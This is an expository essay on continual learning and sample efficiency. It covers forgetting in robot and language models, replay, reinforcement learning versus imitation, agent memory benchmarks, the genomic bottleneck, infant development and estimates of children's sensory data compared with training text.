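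The advantage of replay on the one-arm tasks comes mostly from the third task. Excluding that task, joint training averages 94.9 and replay 96.5. The two-arm tasks are better evidence for replay, because joint training averaged 83 there and replay 97, and no task did better in the mixture than alone. At least on this budget, the robot learned more when it trained on the tasks in turn, with replay of earlier ones, than when it trained on all of them together from the start.

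### How much data a new robot skill takes

Zhu and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations for each one-arm task and 300 for each two-arm task, with a person steering the robot by moving a matching pair of arms. They don't report the smallest number that would have been enough. For the fourth task, 500 demonstrations alone were too few, but the model scored over 90 on it when it also learned the other tasks. With replay, the model scored about 11 points higher on later one-arm tasks than copies that had each learned a single task.

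In simulation, a few minutes of demonstrations can be enough for a pretrained robot model to learn a task. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) used a benchmark with about 5,000 recorded time steps per task, on which GR00T N1.5, a general robot model from Nvidia, averaged a 92 per cent success rate.

In the same experiments, the researchers measured how much of this came from pretraining by comparing three versions of the robot model Pi0 with the same design. The version that started from random weights succeeded 66 per cent of the time, the version pretrained on pictures and text 90 per cent, and the version pretrained on robot recordings as well 86 per cent. On these tasks, general knowledge of pictures and language seems to have mattered more than experience with other robots.

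An adult could probably do most of these tasks after seeing them once, but only with decades of experience handling cups and clothes. General robot models are trained on far less data from physical contact with objects, and pictures and text only partly make up for the difference.

### Teaching a robot one skill after another

Pretraining did not prevent catastrophic forgetting in Zhu and colleagues' robot. After learning five one-arm tasks in sequence without replay, it scored 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. Its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 81 points.

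Very little replay was enough to prevent this. When the researchers kept 2 per cent of the demonstrations, or about ten per task, performance on the earlier tasks did not fall on average. Keeping about one demonstration per task still limited the loss to 9 points. The loss also depended on how often the robot practised the old examples, and it was 21 points when only 5 per cent of the training batches came from old tasks.

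The simulated experiments gave similar results. Without replay, the pretrained models Pi0 and GR00T lost between 56 and 76 percentage points on earlier tasks, and elastic weight consolidation barely helped. When a fifth of the old data was replayed, the pretrained models lost almost nothing, while smaller networks without pretraining lost 13 to 25 points. With only 2 per cent of the old data, the pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points and the smaller networks lost 40 to 50.

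So pretraining greatly reduces how much old data a robot needs to revisit, but the robot still needs some. The pretrained models also recovered seemingly lost skills after a few steps of further training.

Zhu and colleagues think simulated tests make robot models look more resistant to forgetting than they are. The tasks are similar to one another, and some may have been in the pretraining data. Researchers also often scale the robot's movements using statistics from the whole series of tasks, which gives the model information about tasks it has not reached yet. These objections are reasonable, but forgetting without replay was severe in simulation too.

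### A language model's stages

Developers train a language model in a sequence of stages, though the details vary between companies.

1. *Pretraining.* The model's error on each token of text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.
2. *Specialised pretraining.* Some models continue with a large amount of text from one field, such as computer code or mathematics.
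3. *Instruction tuning.* The model learns to imitate good answers to requests. Before this stage it mostly continues whatever text it receives, so a question may lead to more questions.
4. *Preference training.* People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
5. *Reasoning training.* The model learns to work through problems step by step, either by imitating worked solutions or by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

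Each stage mixes many tasks, but the later stages generally don't include all the pretraining data. If large language models forgot as badly as the robots did when trained without replay, instruction tuning would destroy most of what they learned in pretraining.

### What later stages erase

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after further training. They gave both versions the same questions and counted those that only the earlier version answered correctly.

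An average score can hide these losses. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right before a stage and 70 afterwards. Its score has fallen by 10, but it may have lost 15 correct answers and gained 5 others. By the researchers' formula, about 2 of the 15 lost answers would have been lucky guesses, leaving 13 per cent of the questions as real forgetting. They call forgetting below 10 per cent low, 10 to 20 per cent moderate, and above 20 per cent high.

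Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Specialised pretraining caused some forgetting in every subject and rarely improved other subjects. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved mathematics. Training base models to reason caused similar forgetting, but larger gains in mathematics and logic. A few narrowly trained models did much worse, including some trained to reason about code.

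Some of these models may have kept the knowledge but lost the ability to answer in the required form, a loss that is easier to repair than lost facts. One coding model could respond to a question about an American president with a block of code containing the answer. Another refused to choose an option by its letter when the options were numbers.

Most earlier studies in Harmon and colleagues' review found much more forgetting. One likely reason is that these studies trained models on deliberately narrow tasks in sequence, while developers use broad mixtures within each stage. Developers also tend to release only the versions that turn out well, so anyone judging from released models would probably underestimate how easily careless training can do damage.

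Larger models usually forgot slightly less in this study, but one of the earlier studies found that forgetting got worse as models grew.

A model can also lose some of its old skills when it learns to handle a new kind of input. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava, Harun and colleagues, 2026) reports that connecting a vision system to a language model often makes the language model significantly worse at language tasks. The paper's best method reduced this loss by up to 15 per cent compared with the usual training method.

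### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

How a model learns a new task also affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. Some copies learned by imitating example answers, and others by reinforcement learning on the same questions. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare copies that had become equally good at the new task.

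Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Imitation lowered them substantially, most of all after training on mathematics. A robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern on its older skill of opening and closing drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many different ways of answering can earn full marks, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measure closeness with the *KL divergence*. If π₀(y) is the old model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) is the new model's, the divergence is

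KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the models behave identically, and large if the new one often gives answers that the old one rarely gave.

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. Before further training, the model gives A four times as often as B. Reinforcement learning rewards both right answers, so in an idealised case it removes C and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. Training the model to imitate examples that all use B removes both C and A.

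| | Old model | After reinforcement learning | After imitating B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (right) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability of B (right) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Probability of C (wrong) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Divergence from old model | 0 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

Both new models are always right, but the second has changed much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends up with the always-right model that diverges least from the original.

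They then tested whether divergence predicts forgetting, using a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and digits. In further training, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even number, and any odd digit for an odd one. The divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The size of the weight changes, scaled by each weight's importance roughly as in elastic weight consolidation, explained 58 per cent.

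The 96 per cent figure uses the divergence with the two models swapped. The version in the proof explained 93 per cent, so the swap matters little. More importantly, the fit was weaker in real language models, at 71 per cent.

Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends on which answers the model learns from. The small network forgot even less with imitation than with reinforcement learning when the researchers chose examples that kept the divergence as low as possible. A language model that imitated only its own correct answers kept its old skills about as well as one trained with full reinforcement learning.

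Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two kinds of training in released reasoning models. Those models also differ in their data and starting points, so they are a weaker test of the training method, but they show that other differences can hide its advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for the largest models, and they don't know why a large change on the new task disrupts old ones.

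Staying close to the old model limits what reinforcement learning can teach. If the model never produced A or B by itself, there would be nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on skills the model already has in a rough form, and developers still need examples from people to teach other skills.

### Three ways to learn after release

Companies normally stop changing a model's weights when they release it. Further training risks making the model forget what it has learned, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that malicious users could teach a model to be racist if it updated its weights after every piece of feedback. A released model can still learn in context and keep written notes.

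In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids catastrophic forgetting. The simplest version keeps the whole history of earlier work in the model's input, including mistakes and corrections. But the input has a maximum length, and processing a long history costs money each time.

Written memory lasts longer. The model saves notes in files or a database, much as a person keeps a diary, and the harness around it retrieves the relevant ones later. But sequential learning can give worse results than joint learning for notes, as it can for weights. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) had models write general lessons from completed tasks. The models scored 17 to 38 points lower when they revised the lessons repeatedly as new experience arrived than when they wrote them from all the experience at once.

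Notes about one kind of task can also interfere with performance on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a model repaired computer code in 12 rounds and saved useful techniques. The same techniques could raise or lower its overall performance, depending only on whether the harness also retrieved them for other kinds of repair. Keeping separate notes for each kind helped, but somewhat reduced sharing between them.

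Careful management can make learning outside the weights quite stable. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) adapted a model's harness to four text tasks, one after another, using 250 examples of each. The final average score was 76 per cent, and average forgetting was 0.4 per cent.

The third way is to change the weights after release, for example with the sparse memory method of Lin and colleagues. Google's Titans design has a small extra network that updates its weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. In November 2025 Google followed it with Nested Learning, which lets different parts of a model change at different speeds, rather like the hippocampus, which learns quickly, and the neocortex, which learns slowly.

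*Self-distillation*, which Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses in-context learning to train a model's weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a worked example in its input. Another copy, the student, attempts the task without the example, and training moves its answers towards those the teacher would give. The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, so it should stay close to the original model. It can also learn from a demonstration when answers can't be marked automatically.

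### Testing whether experience helps

A model can keep all its old skills and still learn nothing from a month of work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by using software tools, learn from experience. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and the column names are obscure. The agent can look things up to 15 times for each question and scores higher if it needs fewer attempts. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

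To separate learning from general ability, the researchers also run the same agent on each question without its earlier experience. Its *gain* is

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25 per cent. The table gives the average gain across the six domains for several ways of keeping experience.

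| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which shortens long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
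| ACE, which maintains a list of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notes and ACE, but Mem0 did as well as plain context with the same model. Agents learned most when forecasting sales and mapping radio channels. They learned almost nothing from a series of medical studies, although experts had judged that the studies contained a learnable pattern.

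A common failure was holding on to an early mistake despite feedback. The researchers also measured how much earlier experience helped on the first problem after conditions changed, before the agent could learn about the new conditions. It hardly helped GPT-5.4 when the model had its whole history. The model's gain came mostly from repeated practice under the same conditions.

The tested models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the weights, so their results can't show whether weight updates would work better than context.

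*AgentCL*, a benchmark by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents reuse what they learned. It arranges coding, research and language tasks so that part of an earlier solution is useful later, and compares these series with ordinary ones, whose tasks may have little in common. Differences between memory designs were clearer in the series built for reuse. In ordinary series, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. A series of unrelated tasks may therefore reveal little about learning, because agents can reuse little from one task in the next.

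A model can learn to use a memory system well. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory on ten models and found that an added memory system didn't reliably beat the one already in the harness. The researchers then trained a small model while it worked with these systems. Its pass rate on a programming benchmark rose by 16.7 percentage points, and it read far fewer lines of files. Training the weights had improved the model's use of its notes, which suggests that weight training and note-keeping can complement each other.

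### Must the lessons return to the weights?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that language models must learn on the job, partly because adding each skill through training is expensive. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he writes that every skill needs at least hundreds of human experts to write example answers, marking schemes and explanations. He cites job advertisements for people to polish Word documents or draft securities filings. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. A model may also attempt each training problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice.

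The advertisements show how much expert work companies buy, but not how much a model needs to reach a particular level. Some of the work they buy probably goes into rare cases and professional polish. Still, Patel puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year, and companies would have little reason to spend so much if their models could learn professional skills from a few examples.

Patel accepts that such inefficient training can be worth the cost, because a company trains a model once and spreads the expense over billions of sessions, whereas every person has to learn separately. But in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he objects that some skills don't allow so much practice. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task, each with its own copy of the software, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand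 times, and the results may take years. He thinks the same problem has slowed models' progress at using ordinary websites, because the owners block automated repetition.

The other side, as Patel describes it, expects broad training to produce a model that learns quickly within a session. A new employee may take six months to become useful, so a context window that holds six months of work might be enough. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of 40-hour weeks comes to about 2.1 million words, or 2.8 million tokens, which is not far above the 1 million to 2 million that several models already accept. Pictures and video would need much more room.

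Making good use of such a long history is harder than storing it. The agents in Continual Learning Bench could keep their history but captured at most a quarter of the possible gain. Models can learn very well within a session, as GPT-6 Astra did when it learned most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in context. But those games are much shorter than a job, and Patel cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a model may get worse on inputs longer than those it trained on.

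Patel also objects that what a model learns in one session's context is lost to every other session. A shared written memory could pass on some of these lessons, though the experiments on notes suggest that it would need careful sorting. He argues that people compress experience as they learn, which helps them generalise, and that an ever-growing record doesn't compress it.

Some researchers and writers think the lack of continual learning matters less. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning, according to the publication Transformer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims only that models could transform the world without it. Mowshowitz could be right even if Lambert is wrong, since many valuable jobs may consist mostly of tasks that companies can train models to do in advance.

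Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* offers a general reason for learning on the job. The world is so much larger than any learner that no network can store the best response to everything it might meet, so a learner should keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. This is a strong argument against relying only on advance training, but not necessarily against long contexts or notes, which can also help a system adapt as its situation changes.

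Engineers currently make most of the decisions about a learner's training by choosing the data and the order of the stages. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik want the learner to make more of these decisions itself. They propose one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that decides when to use each. They describe how such a learner might work, but do not show that it would need less data.

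Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The public evidence up to October 2026 doesn't support Douglas's forecast, though companies may have better unpublished systems. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from that month, still describes agents as unable to improve reliably from experience over long deployments. Amodei's claim is vaguer and harder to judge. Replay and reinforcement learning have made it easier to add a skill without losing old ones, but agents still don't learn well from experience on the job.

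## What people bring to a new task: evolution and earlier experience

An adult who takes up table tennis can already throw and catch, and a child who starts to read can already talk. Part of this preparation is inborn, and the rest comes from earlier experience. The difference matters for machine learning because engineers can supply experience as training data but would have to build in the equivalent of inborn abilities.

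### What fits in a genome

The human genome is about three billion chemical letters long. There are four kinds of letter, so each takes two bits to store, and the whole genome takes about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Dwarkesh Patel gives a figure of 3GB in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which counts a whole byte for each letter, as in a text file.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome with a list of the brain's connections. The brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells, with at least a thousand connections each. Picking out one cell from 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the list would need

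10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome did nothing but wire the brain. In very small animals the problem does not arise. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and its genome could list all their connections about 2,000 times over.

A small genome can list only a limited amount of knowledge, but that knowledge can still save a lot of practice. Patel concludes that evolution can't have done the equivalent of pretraining, because the genome has no room for the weights, and correcting his figure to 750 megabytes makes this argument stronger. But a genome can specify a circuit without listing its connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. A short rule can also greatly reduce the data needed for learning. Convolutional networks assume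 that an object stays the same when it moves, which takes very little space to write down, so they don't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in every part of the picture.

Zador argues that animals depend heavily on inherited wiring rules, and that most of their behaviour does not come from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In his view, training a neural network corresponds to evolution and learning combined, so comparing it with an animal's learning alone is misleading.

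This argument is strong for deer mice but applies less well to human skills. Zador himself calls people an outlier because they spend so long learning. Evolution also could not have prepared people specifically for reading or driving, so any inborn help with them must come from more general abilities.

### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Zador calls the limit on what the genome can pass on the *genomic bottleneck*. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could still work after passing through such a bottleneck. They used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one, in a repeating cycle.

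1. Train the large network briefly on a task, such as recognising handwritten digits.
2. Give every unit in the large network a label made of ones and zeros. Train the small network to predict the weight between any two units from their labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with these predictions and start again.

For the digits, they repeated the cycle 500 times. The table shows how well the large network did with weights taken directly from its genome. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

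| Task | Weights per number in the genome | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 | 76% | 89% |

A compact set of rules can thus produce a network that is good at a task from the start. The researchers were surprised that the rules did not also make the network learn faster. The photograph network started at a higher level, then improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level by training.

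The compressed networks sometimes helped with a second task. A genome for digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, but a genome for photographs cut the training needed to recognise pictures of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the trained weights worked no better, although it passed on 92 times as many numbers. In another experiment, simulated cheetahs learned to run. Those trained in the ordinary way often found odd solutions, such as sliding along on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

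Producing these genomes took a lot of training on the task itself, so the method moves practice to earlier generations without reducing the total amount. It also feeds learned weights back into the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

The results weaken Patel's argument from size slightly. Fitting a one-terabyte language model into 750 megabytes would require compressing it about 1,300-fold, and a network for the video game *BeamRider* still played almost perfectly after compression of about 3,500-fold. But a language model's weights also store a huge number of separate facts, such as the dates of battles, which no short rule could generate. Patel is surely right that evolution didn't supply that kind of knowledge, though evolution could still have supplied general abilities that make it easier to acquire.

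### What infants seem to know

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people are born with a few systems of *core knowledge* about objects, agents, numbers and the layout of places. According to this theory, infants expect an object to hold together, to follow a continuous path and to affect other objects only by touching them. Tsividis and colleagues built the last of these expectations into EMPA, their program that learns to play simple video games.

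Much of the evidence comes from how long babies look at things. In 1985, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung through a half-turn like a drawbridge, then placed a box in its path. The babies looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped there, as if they knew the hidden box still existed.

Critics think babies may look longer for simpler reasons. In later experiments, babies also looked longer at the half-turn when nothing was in the way, so they may just prefer the larger movement. A five-month-old has also been awake for well over a thousand hours, which is enough time to learn something about objects.

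Newborns and animals raised under controlled conditions provide better evidence of inborn preparation. Zador cites monkeys that had never seen a face but preferred faces when they first saw them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* notes that people seem to recognise face-like shapes even in the womb. Individual faces still have to be learned, so the inborn part seems to be a tendency to notice faces and a circuit suited to telling them apart.

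Other early knowledge seems to come from experience. In an interview published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that most babies do not know at six months that every object falls, but do know it at ten months, after months of throwing toys on the floor from their high chairs.

It is hard to say how much practice core knowledge saves. EMPA's large advantage over a neural network gives a rough idea for simple games, but EMPA also received a perfect list of the objects on the screen, which babies do not get.

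### Inborn rewards

Evolution may also have shaped what people want to learn. Patel suggests that evolution mainly produced good settings for the learning process and good *loss functions*, the measures of error or success that guide learning. He credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions were more important.

This proposal fits the genome's limits well, because a goal takes far less space to specify than the knowledge needed to reach it. Hunger and pain are inborn signals, and curiosity and pleasure in other people's company may be too. Such signals affect both what data a learner gets and how it uses that data. A baby who enjoys looking at faces will spend a lot of time watching people talk, and so will hear a lot of speech.

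The best evidence from machines is that programs do better at games that require exploration when they are rewarded for visiting unfamiliar places. But the program in Dubey and colleagues' experiment had a curiosity reward and still needed over a thousand times as many key presses as people did. If rewards explain much of the human advantage, they must include more than curiosity. Nobody has yet shown how much data a richer set of rewards would save.

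### How much a child sees

LeCun's best-known argument about sample efficiency concerns experience. He calculates that a young child has taken in more data than the largest language models, once the count includes sight. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his original figures. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and has two eyes with a million nerve fibres each. If each fibre carries ten bytes a second, the total is

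16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

or 1.15 petabytes (1,150 terabytes). Ten trillion tokens of text, at two bytes each, take up 20 terabytes. LeCun puts the child's lead at about 50 to one.

The weakest assumption is the ten bytes a second. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the rate by showing films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recording from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each type of cell averaged between 6 and 13 *bits* a second. They estimated 875,000 bits a second for a guinea pig's eye, which has about 100,000 of these cells, and roughly ten times that for a human eye, which has about a million.

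Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the changes from the rows above. The 12-year-old has been awake for 200 million seconds, an average of nearly 13 hours a day.

| Assumption | Visual input (terabytes) | Text (terabytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's original figures, age 4 | 1,150 | 20 | 58 |
| Age 12 instead of 4 | 4,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 40 trillion tokens, as in the largest open training sets | 4,000 | 80 | 50 |
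| 10 bits a second per fibre instead of 80 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| The second eye adds 20% instead of 100%, because both see much the same scene | 300 | 80 | 4 |
| 4 bits of information per token instead of 16 bits of storage | 300 | 20 | 15 |

The last change is necessary because Koch and colleagues measured information, not storage space. Written English is fairly predictable, so each character adds only about one bit of information by a common estimate, or about four bits for a four-character token.

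The final ratio of 15 is probably too high. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as independent, although neighbouring cells partly repeat one another's signals. The rate per cell is also uncertain. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a typical rate of 7.5 bits a second in awake mice, which would lower the ratio to 11. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites averages ranging from about 2 bits a second, in rabbits that saw flashing spots, to 21, in one group of guinea pig cells. Those rates would put the ratio between 3 and 32.

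The estimate depends even more on where along the visual pathway the information is measured. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an estimate of 1.6 billion bits a second for the cones, the light-sensitive cells used in daylight, in one eye. At that rate, a 12-year-old would have received 2,000 times as much information as the text contains. *The restless brain* gives far lower figures for later stages. A million bits a second leave the retina, and only 10,000 reach the part of the visual cortex that receives the signal. At the first of these rates, the child would have received about as much information as the text contains, and at the second, about one-eightieth as much.

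LeCun has since lowered his claim. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he now puts a four-year-old's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes each. His original calculation gives this visual figure if each fibre carries one byte a second, close to the rate Koch and colleagues measured, instead of ten.

Counting in tokens rather than bits reverses the comparison. Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A hundred billion is roughly 300 tokens for every waking second until the age of 18, and one 400th of the 40 trillion in the largest open training sets. Neither unit is clearly right, because most of the bits from the eye describe details nobody needs to learn, while a few hundred tokens a second must leave out some details that matter.

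One objection to LeCun's argument is that visual experience is highly repetitive, because a child may look at the same room for hours. He replies that a learner needs repetition when it learns by predicting missing parts of its input. He has a point, because random noise contains more information than any film but gives a learner nothing to predict. But if repetitive data can be more useful than varied data, the number of bits is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from them. LeCun also says in *Learning Abstractions* that learning this way from video has proved much harder than learning from text. A machine given the same number of bits as a child would therefore not necessarily catch up.

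### People who see or hear less

Patel objects that blind and deaf people receive much less sensory data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If intelligence depended on the volume of data, blindness should severely impair thinking. A rough forum estimate, *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, attributes about 96 per cent of a person's sensory data to sight, 3 per cent to touch and 0.1 per cent to hearing. It counts receptors in the skin rather than the nerve fibres that carry their signals, so its share for touch in particular is little more than a guess.

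Patel gives no evidence about how blind people develop, but research on children largely supports him. Children blind from birth generally learn to talk at about the usual age, and they learn a lot about sight. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a young blind girl who, when asked to look up, kept her head still and raised her hands, whereas sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back. The girl had worked out a meaning for "look" that fitted the way she explored things, with her hands.

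Blind babies usually begin reaching for things they hear several months after sighted babies begin reaching for things they see, and they tend to crawl and walk later too. Sight seems to make it easier to learn about space, but blind children eventually learn much of the same through touch and hearing.

For deaf children, early access to a language matters more than access to sound. Those whose parents sign to them from birth reach the main stages of language at about the same ages as hearing children. But most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom can't sign when the child is born. Deaf children who get little usable language in their first years often have lasting trouble with grammar and tend to be slower to understand that other people can hold false beliefs.

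Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer words than hearing people, yet still become fully intelligent. Some may take in far fewer, but fluent signers express ideas about as fast as speakers do. A deaf child in a signing household may therefore get about as much language as a hearing child, except for the conversations a hearing child overhears while looking elsewhere.

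People who are both deaf and blind miss much more sensory data. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and had little language until she was six, when her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand. She graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Her life shows how far someone can get with touch and good teaching, but she had some early experience of seeing and hearing, and she had a teacher almost to herself. Many people who are deafblind from birth have other medical conditions that affect development, so the effect of the missing data is hard to isolate.

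A defender of LeCun could reply that touch is unusually informative, because a child who handles a cup learns its shape, weight and solidity at once and can choose what to feel next. Sighted children may also see far more than they need, so losing most of that input would do little harm. And blind people learn from conversation much of what others have seen. These replies are plausible, and some sensory experience may still be essential. But they imply that intelligence doesn't depend on the volume of data, so the petabytes that reach the eye don't adequately explain why people learn efficiently.

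### Which skills preparation explains

Preparation explains early progress in reading very well, because five-year-olds already have years of experience with speech when they start. It also explains much of why adults start quickly at table tennis, since they can already control an arm, which the robot's networks could not do when training began. Even with this preparation, people need years of practice to reach an elite level.

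People may need less inborn preparation for English grammar than the speed of their learning suggests. The best BabyLM models start with no knowledge of language and train on about as many words as a child hears, and they do well on grammar tests, though they go over their text many more times.

Machines also benefit from preparation, so comparisons are fairest when both sides have had some. Networks pretrained on photographs can match people at sorting invented objects after a few dozen images, but people are ahead after the first few. Wayve's system could already drive in Britain but still needed far more American driving than a British driver presumably would. According to Patel, language models also still need large amounts of expert material for each new professional skill. Evolution and childhood don't explain this difference very well, because the models already start with a great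 deal of relevant knowledge.

Preparation also does little to explain why people keep their old skills. Extensive pretraining gave Zhu and colleagues' robot model a head start on each task, but the model still lost most of its skill at earlier tasks when it learned new ones without replay.

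## Brain size, extra computation and the learning rule

Earlier experience doesn't account for all of people's advantage over neural networks. The brain might also learn from less data because it is bigger, gets more out of each experience or changes its connections in a better way. People also have more control than a network over what they learn from.

### Synapses and parameters

The brain has 100 trillion to 150 trillion synapses, by common estimates. Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their largest language models, but Dwarkesh Patel puts them at roughly 5 trillion in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. If one synapse were equivalent to one parameter, the brain would be 20 to 30 times larger than these models.

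A synapse is more complicated than a parameter. Its strength changes for fractions of a second after each use, and its effect depends on where it sits on the receiving cell. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical nerve cell, and found that the networks needed five to eight layers. But some of the behaviour the networks imitated may be of no use to the brain, and the experiment didn't test how many nerve cells it would take to imitate an artificial unit.

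In other ways a parameter does more than a synapse. A language model applies the same weights to every token in its input, and a convolutional network applies the same small filter to every part of a picture. The brain can't reuse a synapse like this, so it needs separate ones for each part of the visual field. Many of its synapses also control balance, breathing and movement, which a language model doesn't need.

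*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks why language models remember far more facts than any person does if the brain has so much more capacity. The essay suggests that models may store facts in a shallower, more compact form, which might also make them worse at using those facts. Another likely reason is that nobody lives long enough to read most of those facts, so people's ignorance of them is little evidence about the brain's capacity.

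### How much data a larger model saves

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula, or *scaling law*:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error per token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra error from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited data. Training adjusts the parameters, but A, B, a, b and E are constants that the researchers fitted to the results.

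The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is *compute-optimal* if no other division of the same computation between size and data would give a lower error. To see what this implies, suppose an engineer makes the model 1 per cent larger and the data 1 per cent smaller, which leaves the computation about the same. The size term falls by about a per cent of itself, and the data term rises by about b per cent of itself. At the optimum these changes cancel out, so

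a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ.

Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size term disappears, so the model can reach the same error with less data, D′, as long as

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

Rearranging gives the largest possible saving:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, give an 8.5-fold saving. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their constants, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give a 7.1-fold saving.

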